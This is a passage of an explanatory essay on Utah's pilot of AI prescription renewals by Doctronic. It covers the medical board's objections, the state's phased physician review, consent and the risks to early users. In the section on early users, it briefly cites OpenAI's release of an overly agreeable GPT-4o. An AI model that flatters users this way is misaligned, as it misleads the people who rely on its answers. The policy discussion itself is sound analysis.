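The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the pilot only after it began, and in April called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, since a patient may have developed side effects or need a different dose. It added that patients who keep renewing without a proper assessment can spend years on the wrong treatment. The American College of Physicians also objected to renewals that no physician reviews at the time.

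The state refused, and officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal. This is a good answer for phase one, but the board is mainly worried about the later phases. Officials also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and invited the board to review the results. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

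The strength of the board's medical objection depends on how refills are handled now. In its proposal, Doctronic said that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If that is common, a system that asks every patient about side effects may be more careful than the practice it replaces. However, a patient's own doctor may have test results that the patient doesn't mention. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' health records, and the state's slides list better requirements for such records among the pilot's improvements.

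Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, doesn't oppose AI prescribing but thinks it should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). It is unclear who should set those standards. Doctronic regards its system as practising medicine, which the states regulate, while some experts think it is a medical device that needs the FDA's attention. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

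The pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch, though in July Doctronic expected to move to automated renewals soon. Fierce Healthcare describes a second phase in which physicians check only 10% of cases, a lighter review than the agreement sets out. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and it could continue only if the state extended it. By then, the wider programme had grown. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

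The slow first phase counts in the pilot's favour because a company's timetable didn't decide when review ended. The rule for withdrawal is weaker. The office may cancel Doctronic's agreement whenever it likes, but the rule doesn't specify when it must. In the newer pilots that also treat patients, the company must report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, and the system immediately returns to full physician review.

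### Risks that early users didn't choose

Evaluating a system in use means letting people rely on it before the evidence is complete. The first users bear more of the risk, while later users get a system improved by fixing earlier failures. Medical researchers accept this in drug trials only if volunteers know they are taking part and agree to it. Most people who use AI get no such choice. When OpenAI released the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, its users hadn't agreed to test it, and the customers of an online shop may not know that an agent is handling their complaints.

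Delay also exposes patients to risks they didn't choose. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Patients who can't get a prescription renewed may stop taking a medicine they need. Matt Pavelle, another of the company's founders, attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicines, and about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription. These are the company's figures, and about three months into the pilot the state said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The argument for starting early is stronger where patients have no good alternative, but someone still has to measure whether they are better off.

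Utah deals with part of the objection. Patients must receive notice and give consent, and they can ask for a physician at any point. The state also says patients keep all their legal rights if the system harms them, and that companies must have insurance or be able to pay claims themselves.

The order of the phases also protects the first patients better than the objection suggests. Before they receive anything, the system questions them and a physician approves the prescription. The risk rises for patients who come just after the change to phase two, when a prescription can reach the pharmacy before a physician has seen it. These patients have the greatest need to know which phase they are in.

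Checking afterwards protects people only if someone can still undo the harm. The shop can correct most wrong refunds the same day, so its first customers lose little if the clerk checks after payment. A physician who reviews a renewal a day after it is issued can spare a patient three months on an unsuitable drug, but can't undo a dangerous reaction to the first pill. The state could therefore let physicians review renewals of low-risk medicines afterwards but still require them to approve drugs such as blood thinners in advance.
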